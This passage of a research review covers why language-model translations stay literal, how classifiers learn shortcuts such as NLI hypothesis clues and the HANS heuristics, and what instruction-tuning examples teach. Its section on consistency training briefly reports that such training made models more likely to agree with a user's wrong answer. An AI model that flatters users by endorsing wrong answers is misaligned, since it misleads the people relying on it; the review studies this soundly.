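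The language models in Marmonier and colleagues' comparison used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. The researchers also tried random sampling with five of the models, on a French task that asked for several successive translations. The index for the first translation fell by less than 0.001 for Gemma 4 31B and by 0.018 for the version of OLMo without reinforcement learning, and the other three models fell in between. Sampling lowered the French score of the smaller NLLB model by 0.038. Decoding therefore seems to matter less for language models than for NLLB, perhaps because their later training concentrates probability on fewer outputs.

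### Training after supervised fine-tuning

OLMo's developers have released versions of the model from before and after reinforcement learning, so the two can be compared. The index fell from 0.610 before to 0.603 after, about a quarter of the gap to the human translators. But in French, German and Chinese the drop was only 0.002 to 0.006, and about 40% of the average drop comes from Zulu, Kenyan Swahili and Gujarati, which OLMo translates badly.

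The average error score also rose slightly, from 10.1 to 10.5, and fewer than a third of each version's translations passed the filter. At most, this is weak evidence that reinforcement learning makes translations freer. We can infer little from it about training that rewards natural wording, because the comparison involves a general reasoning model.

### Revising and editing

When Marmonier and colleagues asked the language models for two to five translations of the same passage, each an improvement on the last, the translations became freer. Gemma 4 31B's fifth versions averaged 0.525, well below the professionals' 0.582. But they were not better translations. The model's error score was 3.5 for first versions, 3.4 for second and 4.1 for fifth. The models often stopped early, so the later averages cover fewer passages.

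Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 wrote more naturally when asked to polish a translation. Marmonier and colleagues asked only for an "improved" translation, without mentioning style or polishing, and the second versions were still freer than the first. The effect therefore doesn't require the word "polish", so Li and colleagues' finding is weaker evidence that models have learned a literal meaning of "translate".

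The drop in literalness from the first version to the second may come partly from the first being more literal than a single translation. In French, Gemma 4 31B scored 0.634 for literalness when it had to give only one translation. When the prompt asked for several, its first version scored 0.646 and its second 0.612, so about a third of the drop only reversed the first version's extra literalness.

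In another task, the models edited the professionals' translations. Human editors were slightly more likely to change a draft if it was literal, with a correlation of 0.03. The models were less likely to change a literal draft, with correlations from −0.07 to −0.11. Marmonier and colleagues conclude that models accept literal drafts and target idiomatic ones for revision.

That conclusion is too strong for correlations this small, which explain at most about 1% of the variation. The models rewrote 87% to 99% of the drafts, so they must have changed most of the literal ones too. Of the 2,866 drafts that Gemma 4 31B left alone, 2,360 were from social media. If many of these were short posts with one obvious translation, they would be both literal and in no need of editing, and the correlation would not reflect a preference for literal wording. Except for the final version of OLMo, the models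 also made the text freer more often than more literal.

### With the English in view

Kunz and colleagues tested preferences directly by measuring the probabilities that models gave to ready-made translations. Their 600 English sentences came from film and television subtitles. Each had a stiff Swedish version from an older translation system and a more idiomatic one by a native speaker. For "Poor little thing", the system produced *Stackars lilla sak*, although Swedish speakers use *sak* only for objects. The native speaker suggested *Din stackare*, roughly "you poor one".

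The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the model preferred the idiomatic version, meaning that this version had the lower perplexity:

| Model | Swedish only | With the English sentence | With five earlier sentences as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, pre-trained only | 47.8 | 40.5 | 42.7 |
| EuroLLM 9B, pre-trained only | 49.7 | 41.3 | 45.7 |
| EuroLLM 9B, instruction-tuned | 51.0 | 38.8 | 44.0 |
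| Gemma 3 12B, pre-trained only | 55.3 | 45.5 | 46.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B, instruction-tuned | 58.3 | 48.7 | 57.0 |

Including the English sentence made every model in the table less likely to prefer the idiomatic Swedish. The effect was especially strong for sentences the annotators had tagged as direct translations. For these, the three models that Kunz and colleagues examined more closely preferred the stiff version 37% to 45% of the time without the English, and 54% to 71% of the time with the English and ten earlier sentences.

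The pre-trained models showed the same shift without any instruction tuning, so SFT on human translations can't be its only source. Pre-training text contains many translations, often next to their originals, and a model could learn from them that Swedish following an English sentence tends to stay close to it. Instruction tuning raised the preference for idiomatic Swedish in some models and lowered it in others.

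Kunz and colleagues attribute the shift to the English sentence, but every prompt that included the English also included an instruction to translate. The instruction could have caused some of the shift. Testing a prompt with the English sentence but without the instruction would help to separate the two effects.

### Translated style without a source text

Valentini and colleagues found signs of translation even in speeches that two models wrote directly in German and Spanish. Stiff prompts probably weren't the cause, because native speakers wrote the German and Spanish instructions in their own words. Machine writing doesn't fully explain the effect either. With training data restricted to confirmed native speakers, their classifiers found little or no sign of translation in the models' English, but labelled 18 to 26 percentage points more of the models' German texts as translated.

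Valentini and colleagues found less of the problem in Greek and Pashto than in German and Spanish. They suggest that the training data for Greek and Pashto may contain fewer translations for the models to imitate. If models composed in English internally and then translated, one might expect the problem to be worse in languages with less training data. The finding therefore favours training data over internal translation as the explanation, though Greek and Pashto also differ more from English in word order, and the Pashto classifier was only 87.5% accurate.

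The models mostly avoided rare words typical of translated German, such as *äußerst* ("extremely"), but their use of common words like *auch* was closer to translators'. Valentini and colleagues think that training on human preferences may have removed the habits readers notice. Both models had also been through instruction tuning, so the study can't show that the remaining habits come from pre-training alone.

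### Does reasoning make translations freer?

A model that reasons before it answers could compare several renderings and reject a stiff one. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Utterance to Vividity*, report that reasoning models do translate film and television subtitles more freely than ordinary chat models. Marmonier and colleagues mostly found no significant effect of reasoning:

| Model | Index without reasoning | Index with reasoning |
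|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.623 | 0.617 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.614 | 0.611 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.595 | 0.594 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.613 | 0.603 |

Only the difference for Gemma 4 E4B was statistically significant.

Marmonier and colleagues asked for a translation and avoided mentioning style, whereas Cui and colleagues told the models to be colloquial, "expressive and vivid", and to convey the atmosphere and emotions of the original. Reasoning may help a model follow an instruction to translate freely without changing what it does when the prompt just says "translate". Cui and colleagues interpret their result similarly.

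Marmonier and colleagues switched reasoning on and off within one model, whereas the subtitle study compared different models. It also measured freedom of translation only indirectly, through the BLEU similarity between models' translations. For English–Chinese, pairs of chat models (GPT-4o, Qwen-Max and Claude Opus 4.1) scored 49 to 58, while the reasoning models GPT-5 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 scored 35 to 43 with the chat models and with each other. Cui and colleagues take low similarity as a sign of free translation, but unusual mistakes would lower it too. The reasoning models' wording was also slightly further from the human translations than the chat models' was.

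Ratings by other language models give somewhat better support. On a 100-point scale for vividness in English–Chinese translation, DeepSeek-R1 scored 70.8 and the chat model DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 63.5, though their accuracy was almost equal. Settling the question would require testing one model with reasoning on and off, under both a neutral prompt and one that asks for vivid language.

Reasoning may change little under a neutral prompt because of how models reason. Rajaee, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Reasoning Capability on Machine Translation in Large Language Models*, found that models usually split the text into segments and translated them in order, without weighing alternatives or going back. They counted the words "Wait" and "Alternatively" as signs of a new attempt, and DeepSeek-R1 averaged about one such word per ten texts. This count will miss alternatives that a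 model introduces in other words. Reasoning also slightly lowered translation quality for all four models they tested, whereas it improved the error scores of Gemma and Qwen in Marmonier and colleagues' direct translation task.

Reasoning can help a model translate when the right choice of word depends on other sentences. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports better choices of pronouns and other words in such cases, and the models that were already strongest improved the most. Stiff wording is a different problem, because it can occur even in a sentence that needs no context.

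### How much the references can explain

A model that imitated its references perfectly would be exactly as literal as they are. Human translations differ from text that native speakers wrote themselves, so literal references can explain why machine translations differ from it too, but not why a model is more literal than the references it learned from. In Luo and colleagues' models, beam search accounts for the extra literalness.

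It is often unclear how literal the reference translations used to fine-tune a language model were. Cui and colleagues had GPT-4o translate human translations back into the original language and measured how closely the results matched the original wording. For English–German, BLEU was 15.0 for film and television subtitles, 25.0 for news commentary, and 19.9 and 27.6 for two collections of EU law. If this reflects how literal the translations were, a model fine-tuned on news and legal texts would learn from references more literal than the average professional translation. But stock legal phrases are easier to recover, which would raise the scores for legal texts regardless of how literally they were translated.

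Fine-tuning on free translations doesn't guarantee free output either. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 14B on human subtitle translations. In English–Chinese, the human translations scored 71.5 for vividness and the fine-tuned model 59.1, about the same as GPT-4o. The model fell 7 to 18 points short in five of the six translation directions. Subtitle translators often rely on the picture, which the model never saw, and two good translators may phrase the same line differently. When a model can't predict which free version a translator would choose, a literal one may still be its most probable output.

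Better references still help. Li and colleagues changed only the references in their retraining experiment, so the other causes in this section can't easily explain why training on polished references produced more natural output. *LLM Reasoning for Machine Translation* (2025) also found that improving or adding to the translations in the fine-tuning set helped more than training a model to reason before translating.

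Most likely, models learn a tendency to translate literally in pre-training, the reference translations in fine-tuning strengthen or weaken it, and always choosing the most probable wording makes the output even more literal. No one knows how much each step contributes in any current language model. OLMo would be a good model to study because its developers publish its training data and its pre-trained version, but Marmonier and colleagues tested it only after supervised fine-tuning.

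## How do classifiers come to learn a shortcut instead of the intended distinction?

A classifier can learn a shortcut when its training data contain a clue that predicts the label nearly as well as the intended distinction and is easier to extract. Much of the evidence comes from natural language inference (NLI), in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and judges how they are related. The hypothesis is an *entailment* if it must be true given the premise, a *contradiction* if it can't be true, and *neutral* if it might be true. Each pair has one correct label, so researchers can write pairs for which a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. The classic experiments date from 2018 to 2020 and used models that are tiny by 2026 standards.

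### Clues in the hypothesis

The best-known NLI datasets, SNLI and MNLI, each contain several hundred thousand pairs. Crowd workers saw a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, give this example, for the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock":

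| Label | Hypothesis | Typical clue |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | There are at least three people on a loading dock. | A vaguer description |
| Neutral | A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family. | An added purpose |
| Contradiction | A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. | A negation |

Workers seem to have relied on a few quick tricks. Some may have come from the instructions for SNLI, where the sample entailment for two dogs running through a field was about "animals outdoors". Both words are among the five most typical of SNLI entailments. The words most typical of contradictions include "sleeping", which rules out most other activities, and "cat", probably because so many premises describe dogs.

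To measure how much these clues reveal, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, did the same with a small neural network. The table compares their accuracy with that of always guessing the most common label:

| Dataset | Most common label | Gururangan and colleagues | Poliak and colleagues |
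|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MNLI, same genres as in training | 35.4% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MNLI, other genres | 35.2% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

A classifier that never sees the premise can't be judging what follows from it, yet these classifiers labelled two thirds of SNLI correctly.

Hypotheses can contain clues even when crowd workers didn't write them. Poliak and colleagues tested a hypothesis-only model on ten datasets, and on six it did better than always guessing the most common label. Other researchers had generated one of those six automatically from existing annotations. On that dataset the model scored 86.6%, while the best published result was 80.6%.

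In very small datasets, clues may also arise by chance. *Pathologies of Pre-trained Language Models in Few-shot Fine-tuning* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) fine-tuned BERT on nine film reviews, which raised its accuracy from 50% to 60%. The model identified negative reviews largely by common words unrelated to sentiment, according to estimates of how much each word contributed to its answers. With only nine reviews, some common words will inevitably occur more often under one label than the other. Words such as "bad" and "good" became important only with about ten times as many reviews.

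These results show that the clues exist, but a model given both sentences might not use those clues. Gururangan and colleagues therefore divided the test pairs into "easy" ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier labelled correctly, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three NLI models from that period scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on the clues. However, a model that used only the same clues would have failed on nearly all the hard pairs, so the best model must have used the premise as well. Some of the gap may also be due to the hard pairs being more difficult in other ways.

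### Three heuristics

Some shortcuts depend on how the premise and hypothesis relate. About 8.8% of the entailed hypotheses in SNLI use only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the other hypotheses. Since the three labels are about equally common, a hypothesis that adds no words is an entailment roughly 96% of the time.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built the HANS test set to find out whether models use this pattern. It targets three heuristics:

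- *Lexical overlap*: the premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words.
- *Subsequence*: the premise entails any unbroken string of its words.
- *Constituent*: the premise entails any complete phrase or clause within it.

Each heuristic is a special case of the one before. HANS has 10,000 pairs for each, generated from templates, and the heuristic gives the wrong answer for half of them. A model passes on those pairs if it answers either "neutral" or "contradiction". The table shows how BERT scored after fine-tuning on MNLI, where its ordinary test accuracy was 84%:

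| Heuristic | Example where it is right | BERT's accuracy | Example where it is wrong | BERT's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | 95% | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. | 16% |
| Subsequence | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | 99% | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. | 4% |
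| Constituent | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted. → The judges shouted. | 98% | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. | 16% |

Guessing would give about 50% accuracy in every cell, so BERT was consistently following the heuristics. It still recognised about half of the cases where a clause after a word like "if" need not be true, but none of the cases where the subject and object were swapped.

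The test's difficulty doesn't explain this pattern. Three linguists who took it averaged 97%. Crowd workers averaged only 76%, but did about equally well whether the right answer was entailment (75%) or not (77%).

### Why MNLI supports the heuristics

McCoy and colleagues counted the MNLI training pairs that fit each heuristic and those that contradict it:

| Heuristic | Pairs that support it | Pairs that contradict it |
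|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 |

The 261 exceptions to the overlap heuristic make up 0.07% of MNLI's 392,702 training pairs. In experiments by Warstadt and colleagues, not much more than that (0.1%) was enough for RoBERTa-base to learn a verb rule instead of a title-case rule. But 133 of the 261 exceptions have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, such as "I don't care" and "I care". A model can classify these correctly with another shortcut, by answering "contradiction" whenever the negation disappears.

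The exceptions probably also make up a smaller share of the training loss than in that artificial dataset, because MNLI contains many other pairs that are hard for a model. All 100 copies of BERT in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* misclassified the same 526 of 9,815 development pairs, and McCoy and colleagues thought some of the labels were wrong. If pairs like these 526 are about as common in the training set, they outnumber the 261 exceptions by about 80 to 1.

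To test whether the training data were responsible, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs built from the HANS templates. BERT then scored 100% on all six parts of HANS, and its MNLI accuracy rose from 84.1% to 84.4%. BERT could therefore learn the distinctions but had not learned them from MNLI alone.

The extra pairs could also teach new shortcuts. In one HANS template, a passive premise entails the hypothesis, as with the lawyer and the actor in the table. In another it doesn't, as with "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers". When the researchers left the second template out of the added data, BERT labelled all pairs from that template as entailments. When they left out the first, BERT got every pair from it wrong, although it had scored 100% on those pairs before any HANS-like pairs were added. It had apparently learned to choose the label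 by whether the premise was passive.

Other lessons transferred better. BERT scored 100% on subject–object swaps even when the added data contained none.

### The same data, different rules

The 0% score on subject–object swaps came from a single training run. McCoy, Min and Linzen later fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, whose scores on these swaps ranged from 0% to 66%. The copies started from the same pre-trained weights and used the same training pairs. They differed only in the order of those pairs and in the random starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT.

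The copies had nearly identical scores on ordinary development pairs, and two copies gave the same label to 93% of those pairs on average. On the HANS pairs where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer, the copies' accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%.

Ordinary accuracy barely depends on these exceptions. If MNLI's development set has the same share of them as its training set, a copy that got them all right would score less than 0.07 points higher than one that got them all wrong. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end at many different solutions that fit the data about equally well. Later work supports this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues found that copies that did relatively well on the overlap exceptions lay in separate basins of the loss landscape from those that failed. A basin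 is a region of possible weights where the loss is low, and moving from one to another means passing through weights that fit the data worse.

So the training data and the pre-trained weights together don't determine which rule a model learns, though the data do limit the possibilities. The copies were fairly consistent on the other five parts of HANS. Chance affected how strongly each copy followed the overlap heuristic, but none did much better than guessing on the overlap exceptions as a whole, so none reliably learned the intended rule for them.

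This result also means that another run could have given BERT a considerably better score on swaps in the original HANS experiments. The same problem persists in *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on discovering shortcuts automatically, where ordinary fine-tuning of BERT gave 84.6% on MNLI but only 9.5% on the overlap exceptions, with a spread of 9.8 points.

### Larger language models

Large models in 2026 can easily tell who visited whom, so HANS is no longer a demanding test of ability. It can still show whether fine-tuning leads a model to ignore that information. For example, *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) uses it this way to test Llama-2 7B after fine-tuning on MNLI. There is little published evidence on how current frontier models score on HANS, with or without such fine-tuning.

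Word overlap still seems to matter for larger models. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) tested several of them on inferences involving metaphors. The models generally did worse when the premise and hypothesis shared fewer words and when the sentences were longer. This is weaker evidence than a HANS score because rewording can make an inference harder for a careful reader too, and the comparison doesn't isolate pairs where overlap points to the wrong answer.

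Fine-tuning experiments provide clearer evidence that size alone doesn't prevent shortcuts. In the medical experiment by Gao and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B learned to follow unsupported diagnostic suggestions even though 30% of the suggestions in its training data were wrong. The next experiment removed the examples that contradicted the shortcut.

### Restaurant reviews that mention ambiance

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, fine-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. They filtered the reviews so that every positive one in the training data mentioned ambiance and no negative one did. This produced 4,038 training examples, half of which they used for the first round of fine-tuning. The 4,279 reviews that broke the pattern became the test set:

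| | Positive review | Negative review |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions ambiance | Training | Test (shortcut predicts positive) |
| Doesn't mention ambiance | Test (shortcut predicts negative) | Training |

The design is the same as the one with red squares and blue circles. One training review is a complaint that the restaurant didn't have the first five things the customers ordered. Its correct rating is 0, which a model could learn to give either because the review is a complaint or because it doesn't mention ambiance.

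After fine-tuning, the models followed the shortcut on 40.3% of the counterexamples on average. No training example contradicted the shortcut, so the models' answers on the other 60% probably reflect how easily large pre-trained models recognise sentiment. BERT, by contrast, followed the overlap heuristic on most HANS exceptions, although MNLI contained some evidence against it. The tasks differ too much to attribute the difference in results to model size alone.

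Africa and Mani's 40.3% figure excludes training runs in which the model did not learn the shortcut, so the average for all runs would be lower. Some mistakes would also match the shortcut by chance, since even a model that had not learned it would misjudge some reviews.

An overall percentage can't show which rule the models learned, either. Suppose a model gives a high rating only if a review is positive *and* mentions ambiance. It would follow the shortcut on every positive counterexample and on none of the negative ones. If 40% of the counterexamples were positive, this model would score 40%, the same as one that used ambiance instead of sentiment at random 40% of the time. Scoring the positive and negative counterexamples separately would distinguish the two models.

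### Consistency training

Africa and Mani then tested whether consistency training would weaken the shortcut. This family of methods trains a model to agree with itself, usually without correct labels. Five of the seven methods they tried had the model produce new answers, then selected or revised those answers to use as training targets. One of these methods kept an answer only if the model gave an equivalent one in another format. The remaining two methods trained the model to respond the same way to a prompt with and without a misleading cue.

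Across all seven methods, the shortcut became weaker in 86 of 173 runs, or about half. None of the five answer-generating methods changed the shortcut's average strength by more than 4 percentage points in the main experiments. Of the two cue-based methods, matching the model's outputs weakened the shortcut by 13.2 points on average, while matching its internal activations strengthened it by 9.5. Neither method's direction was consistent enough across runs to be statistically significant.

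A model that always goes by ambiance answers consistently, so consistency doesn't reveal that it has the wrong rule. The extra reviews may not have helped either, because they would also fit both rules if they came from the unused half of the filtered set. The same methods did change other behaviours. In about three quarters of runs, for instance, they made models more likely to agree with a user's wrong answer.

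Results differed for the largest models, which have 70 billion parameters. Consistency training weakened the shortcut in 9 of 10 runs with these models, by 25.5 points on average. But the ten runs applied five methods to only two fine-tuned models, so they are not ten independent tests. More training runs at that size would show whether large models respond differently.

### When a shortcut works in deployment

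A shortcut that gives the right answers in actual use is arguably not an error. Gururangan and colleagues point out that the clues in NLI data don't make any single example incorrect. Poliak and colleagues accept that a model might reasonably use world knowledge to judge a hypothesis without its premise, but they are concerned about knowledge that is only about a dataset's quirks.

HANS scores can also exaggerate the practical cost of a shortcut. The overlap heuristic gives the right answer for 89% of the MNLI training pairs to which it applies, but for only half of the pairs in HANS. A low HANS score is therefore good evidence about which rule a model follows, but it doesn't predict the model's error rate in use. That depends on how often the rules disagree there. If $d$ is the share of inputs on which the shortcut is wrong, and $s$ is how often the model follows it on those inputs, then

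$$\text{error rate due to the shortcut} = d \times s$$

With $s$ at 0.403, as in the ambiance experiment, the shortcut would cause errors on only 0.8% of reviews if 2% of them broke the pattern. But the pattern existed only because Africa and Mani had filtered the data. Of the 8,317 reviews in their two sets combined, 51% break it. On such a mix, the shortcut would cause the same models to make errors on about 21% of reviews.

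So the objection holds only while $d$ stays small, and ordinary testing can't establish that it will. A test set filtered like the training data would have shown no shortcut errors. Similarly, a classifier that relies on the surgical ink in the skin-cancer photographs could do well in the clinic and fail on photographs that patients take at home.

Average accuracy can also be the wrong standard. If someone checks one claim against several documents with an NLI model that uses only the claim, the model will give the same answer for every document, however well it scores on SNLI. In the medical experiment by Gao and colleagues, the suggestions in the training data were usually right, so a doctor might reasonably give them some weight. But the model was much less accurate when a suggestion was misleading, which is when a doctor would most need an independent diagnosis.

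## What do instruction-tuning examples teach beyond their own tasks?

A model instruction-tuned on about a thousand requests and responses can answer requests unlike any of them. It may have learned to follow instructions, or only what an answer looks like, with the rest coming from pre-training. The training data are consistent with both explanations, because every good response follows its instructions and also looks like an answer. Most of the evidence suggests that the examples teach the format, length and tone of responses more reliably than the meaning of instructions.

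### A thousand examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that later training teaches it which formats, of those it has already learned, to use with people. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) still describes this as a dominant view.

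To test the hypothesis, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples to produce a model called LIMA. They took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit writing forum, and wrote another 200 themselves. The prompts varied widely, but the responses all had the style of a helpful assistant. Crowd workers then compared LIMA's responses with other models' on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's response at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an earlier OpenAI model, 65% of the time. LIMA also did better than Alpaca 65B, a version of the same LLaMA model tuned on 52,000 examples.

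Adding just 30 example conversations to the training data raised the share of excellent replies in test conversations from 45.2% to 76.1%. Adding six examples with structural requirements, such as a product page with set headings, was enough for the model to write a marketing plan with the requested sections, even though no training example was a marketing plan.

These results fit the hypothesis, as does the finding that 32 sentence pairs are enough to get Llama-2 to translate. But some of the measurements reward format directly. To test the effect of more data on a smaller model, Zhou and colleagues had ChatGPT grade the responses from 1 to 6 and told it to give the top grade only to responses with headings, bullet points or numbered lists. Sixteen times as much data did not improve the grades. A measure that depends on format could level off once the model has learned the format, even if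 it is still learning other things.

### What more examples add

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, checked whether answers were correct as well as whether a judge liked them. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's examples and others on 1,000 examples of a single task, either school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset or questions that need several steps of reasoning. GPT-4o judged which response was better, and could also choose neither.

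| Test | Accuracy after LIMA examples | Accuracy after task examples | Judge preferred LIMA version | Judge preferred task version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Multi-step questions | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

In maths, the judge overwhelmingly preferred the model that was usually wrong. Its preferences matched accuracy on the multi-step questions, so such comparisons aren't always misleading, but a high win rate alone can't show that a model has learned a task.

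Raghavendra and colleagues also found that format errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, while accuracy kept rising. They conclude that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification. Their evidence that the later gains came from better reasoning is weaker. Across four versions of the model, the total number of maths mistakes correlated closely with reasoning errors ($r^2 = 0.98$), but also with format errors ($r^2 = 0.93$). With so few versions, almost any count that falls steadily would give a high correlation. The researchers also accept that the extra examples may have helped the model apply reasoning abilities it already had.

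### How much of the change is superficial?

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure the superficial part of alignment. They trained only the output layer of Llama 2 to imitate Llama 2's chat version. The output layer turns the model's final internal representation into scores for the next token. This training removed toxic and unsafe responses as completely as the full chat training did. It also recovered 78% of the chat version's improvement in truthfulness and 58% of its improvement in maths.

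One test problem asked for the total cost of three dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 a dozen and six dozen cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. The base model added the three prices. With the new output layer, it multiplied each price by the right quantity and laid out the steps, but then gave the sum of 204, 160 and 330 as 894 instead of 694. The format had improved part of the reasoning, so it is hard to separate format from reasoning.

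Equating "superficial" with "learnable in the output layer" is also debatable. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, see no reason for that restriction. They ask instead how much information a model needs before it can do a task well. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define

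$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P} \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

where $P$ is a program that can use the model. The program may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights. On this definition, the hypothesis claims that a pre-trained model makes the shortest program small for many otherwise complex tasks. Nobody can compute the minimum exactly, but any program that reaches the score gives an upper limit.

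A 3,992-bit program (about 500 bytes) raised Olmo 3 7B's BLEU score for English–French translation from 22.6 to 34.4. A 4,358-bit program brought the 32-billion-parameter version to 72.2% on GSM8K, where no pre-trained model in the study scored above 29.6% unaided. Models needed far longer programs to reach their best scores. After pre-training alone, Olmo 3 7B needed about 5 million bits for its best maths result. After full post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly helped, but that training had included GSM8K problems.

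These figures help explain why Vergara-Browne and colleagues support the hypothesis and Raghavendra and colleagues criticise it. A little information can produce a good score even if the best score needs much more. But five hundred bytes is enough to explain what a task is, so a program's length doesn't show whether it conveys format or meaning.

### Responses without instructions

If the look of the answers is what matters, training should work without the instructions. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two models on LIMA's 1,030 responses, including those from its conversations, with the instructions left blank. This training can't directly teach which response belongs to which instruction.

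They also trained models on single tasks, such as writing a poem from its title. A language model then compared each model's responses to general requests with those of an ordinary instruction-tuned version, adjusting for length. A win rate of 50% would mean the two were equally good.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Varied responses, no instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
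| School maths | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

The models trained on responses without instructions came close to the ordinary instruction-tuned models. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that pre-training had already taught the models which responses suit which instructions. Before any fine-tuning, Llama 2 gave an instruction's own response a higher probability than a response to some other instruction in 80.4% of comparisons. After instruction tuning, the figure was 77.4%. The untuned model may fail to answer because it gives other text, such as a further question, a higher probability than either response. Training on responses makes answers in general more likely, and the model already tends to rank the right answer above others because of its pre-training.

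Ninety-nine of the responses began by rephrasing the request, which might have revealed their instructions. But after GPT-4 rewrote those openings, OLMo's win rate was almost the same, at 43.3%. Another concern is that developers increasingly include instruction data in pre-training. OLMo's developers had not deliberately done so, and its results were similar to Llama's.

### When the trained style persists

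Although the responses in their training data would be wrong for most requests, all the single-task models except the chess models answered many general requests sensibly. When Hewitt and colleagues asked how US states got their names, the recipe model wrote a list about the states, with hyphens like those in the ingredient lists it was trained on. The maths model used the notation of its training data for very similar problems. For most other prompts, it wrote ordinary text but ended with GSM8K's marker for a final answer, four hash signs and a number. The open model Tulu 3 similarly picked up a stock phrase from its examples.

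The chess models answered almost everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues think this is partly because games begin in such predictable ways. The prompts could also be a cause. The poem prompts had the form "Write a poem called X", and the recipe, maths and Python prompts also made the task clear, so all four datasets fit the rule "follow the request in the prompt". The chess prompts contained only the two players' ratings. Adding "Write a chess game between players with these ratings" would test whether this matters. But the lack of a request can't be the whole explanation, because training on varied responses worked without any requests.

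A model fine-tuned for one task may behave like a general chatbot when a user asks for something else, so Hewitt and colleagues recommend that developers test it as one before release.

### Three rules in place of training

To find out how small a change is enough, Hewitt and colleagues left Llama 2's weights alone and adjusted its next-token probabilities with three handwritten rules. For a token $w$ after the text $x$, the new probability is

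$$p(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\, e^{r(w,x)}}{\sum_{w'} p_{\text{base}}(w' \mid x)\, e^{r(w',x)}}$$

where $r$ adds up the scores from the rules:

- The token that ends a response gets a score of $15i/250$ after $i$ tokens, so longer responses become more likely to stop.
- Fifteen tokens get fixed scores, such as −5 for "I", −6 for "should" and +1 for an exclamation mark.
- Every token already in the response gets −1.5, which discourages repetition.

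A score of −5 makes a token about 150 times less likely relative to tokens with a score of zero. With all three rules, Llama 2's win rate rose from 2.4% to 24.4%, about the same as after training on school maths. Without the ending rule it was 10.4%, without the repetition rule 14.3%, and without the fixed scores 16.3%.

None of the rules depends on what the instruction means, so the model's ability to give a relevant answer must come from pre-training. The researchers chose the rules by hand, and Hewitt writes in a blog post, also titled *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, that fine-tuning on one task probably doesn't teach these rules. The experiment still shows that a change this simple can make a pre-trained model roughly follow instructions, though much less well than a model trained on varied responses.

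### Instructions without their meaning

In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) kept the instructions but removed most of their meaning. They fine-tuned a 770-million-parameter T5 model on 756 tasks and tested it on 119 others. Each prompt normally contained a definition of the task and one or two solved examples.

One definition asked which of two sentences would make a story incoherent. Kung and Peng reduced it to "Label: 1. Label: 2.", which would fit the opposite task equally well. For tasks with free-text answers, they deleted the entire definition. In a separate experiment, they kept the definitions but trained the model with solved examples that had wrong answers in the right format.

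The model did almost as well when trained and tested with the stripped definitions as with the originals. Training on solved examples that had wrong answers also made little difference when each task had at most 50 training items. With 200 items per task, the model trained with correct examples did slightly better.

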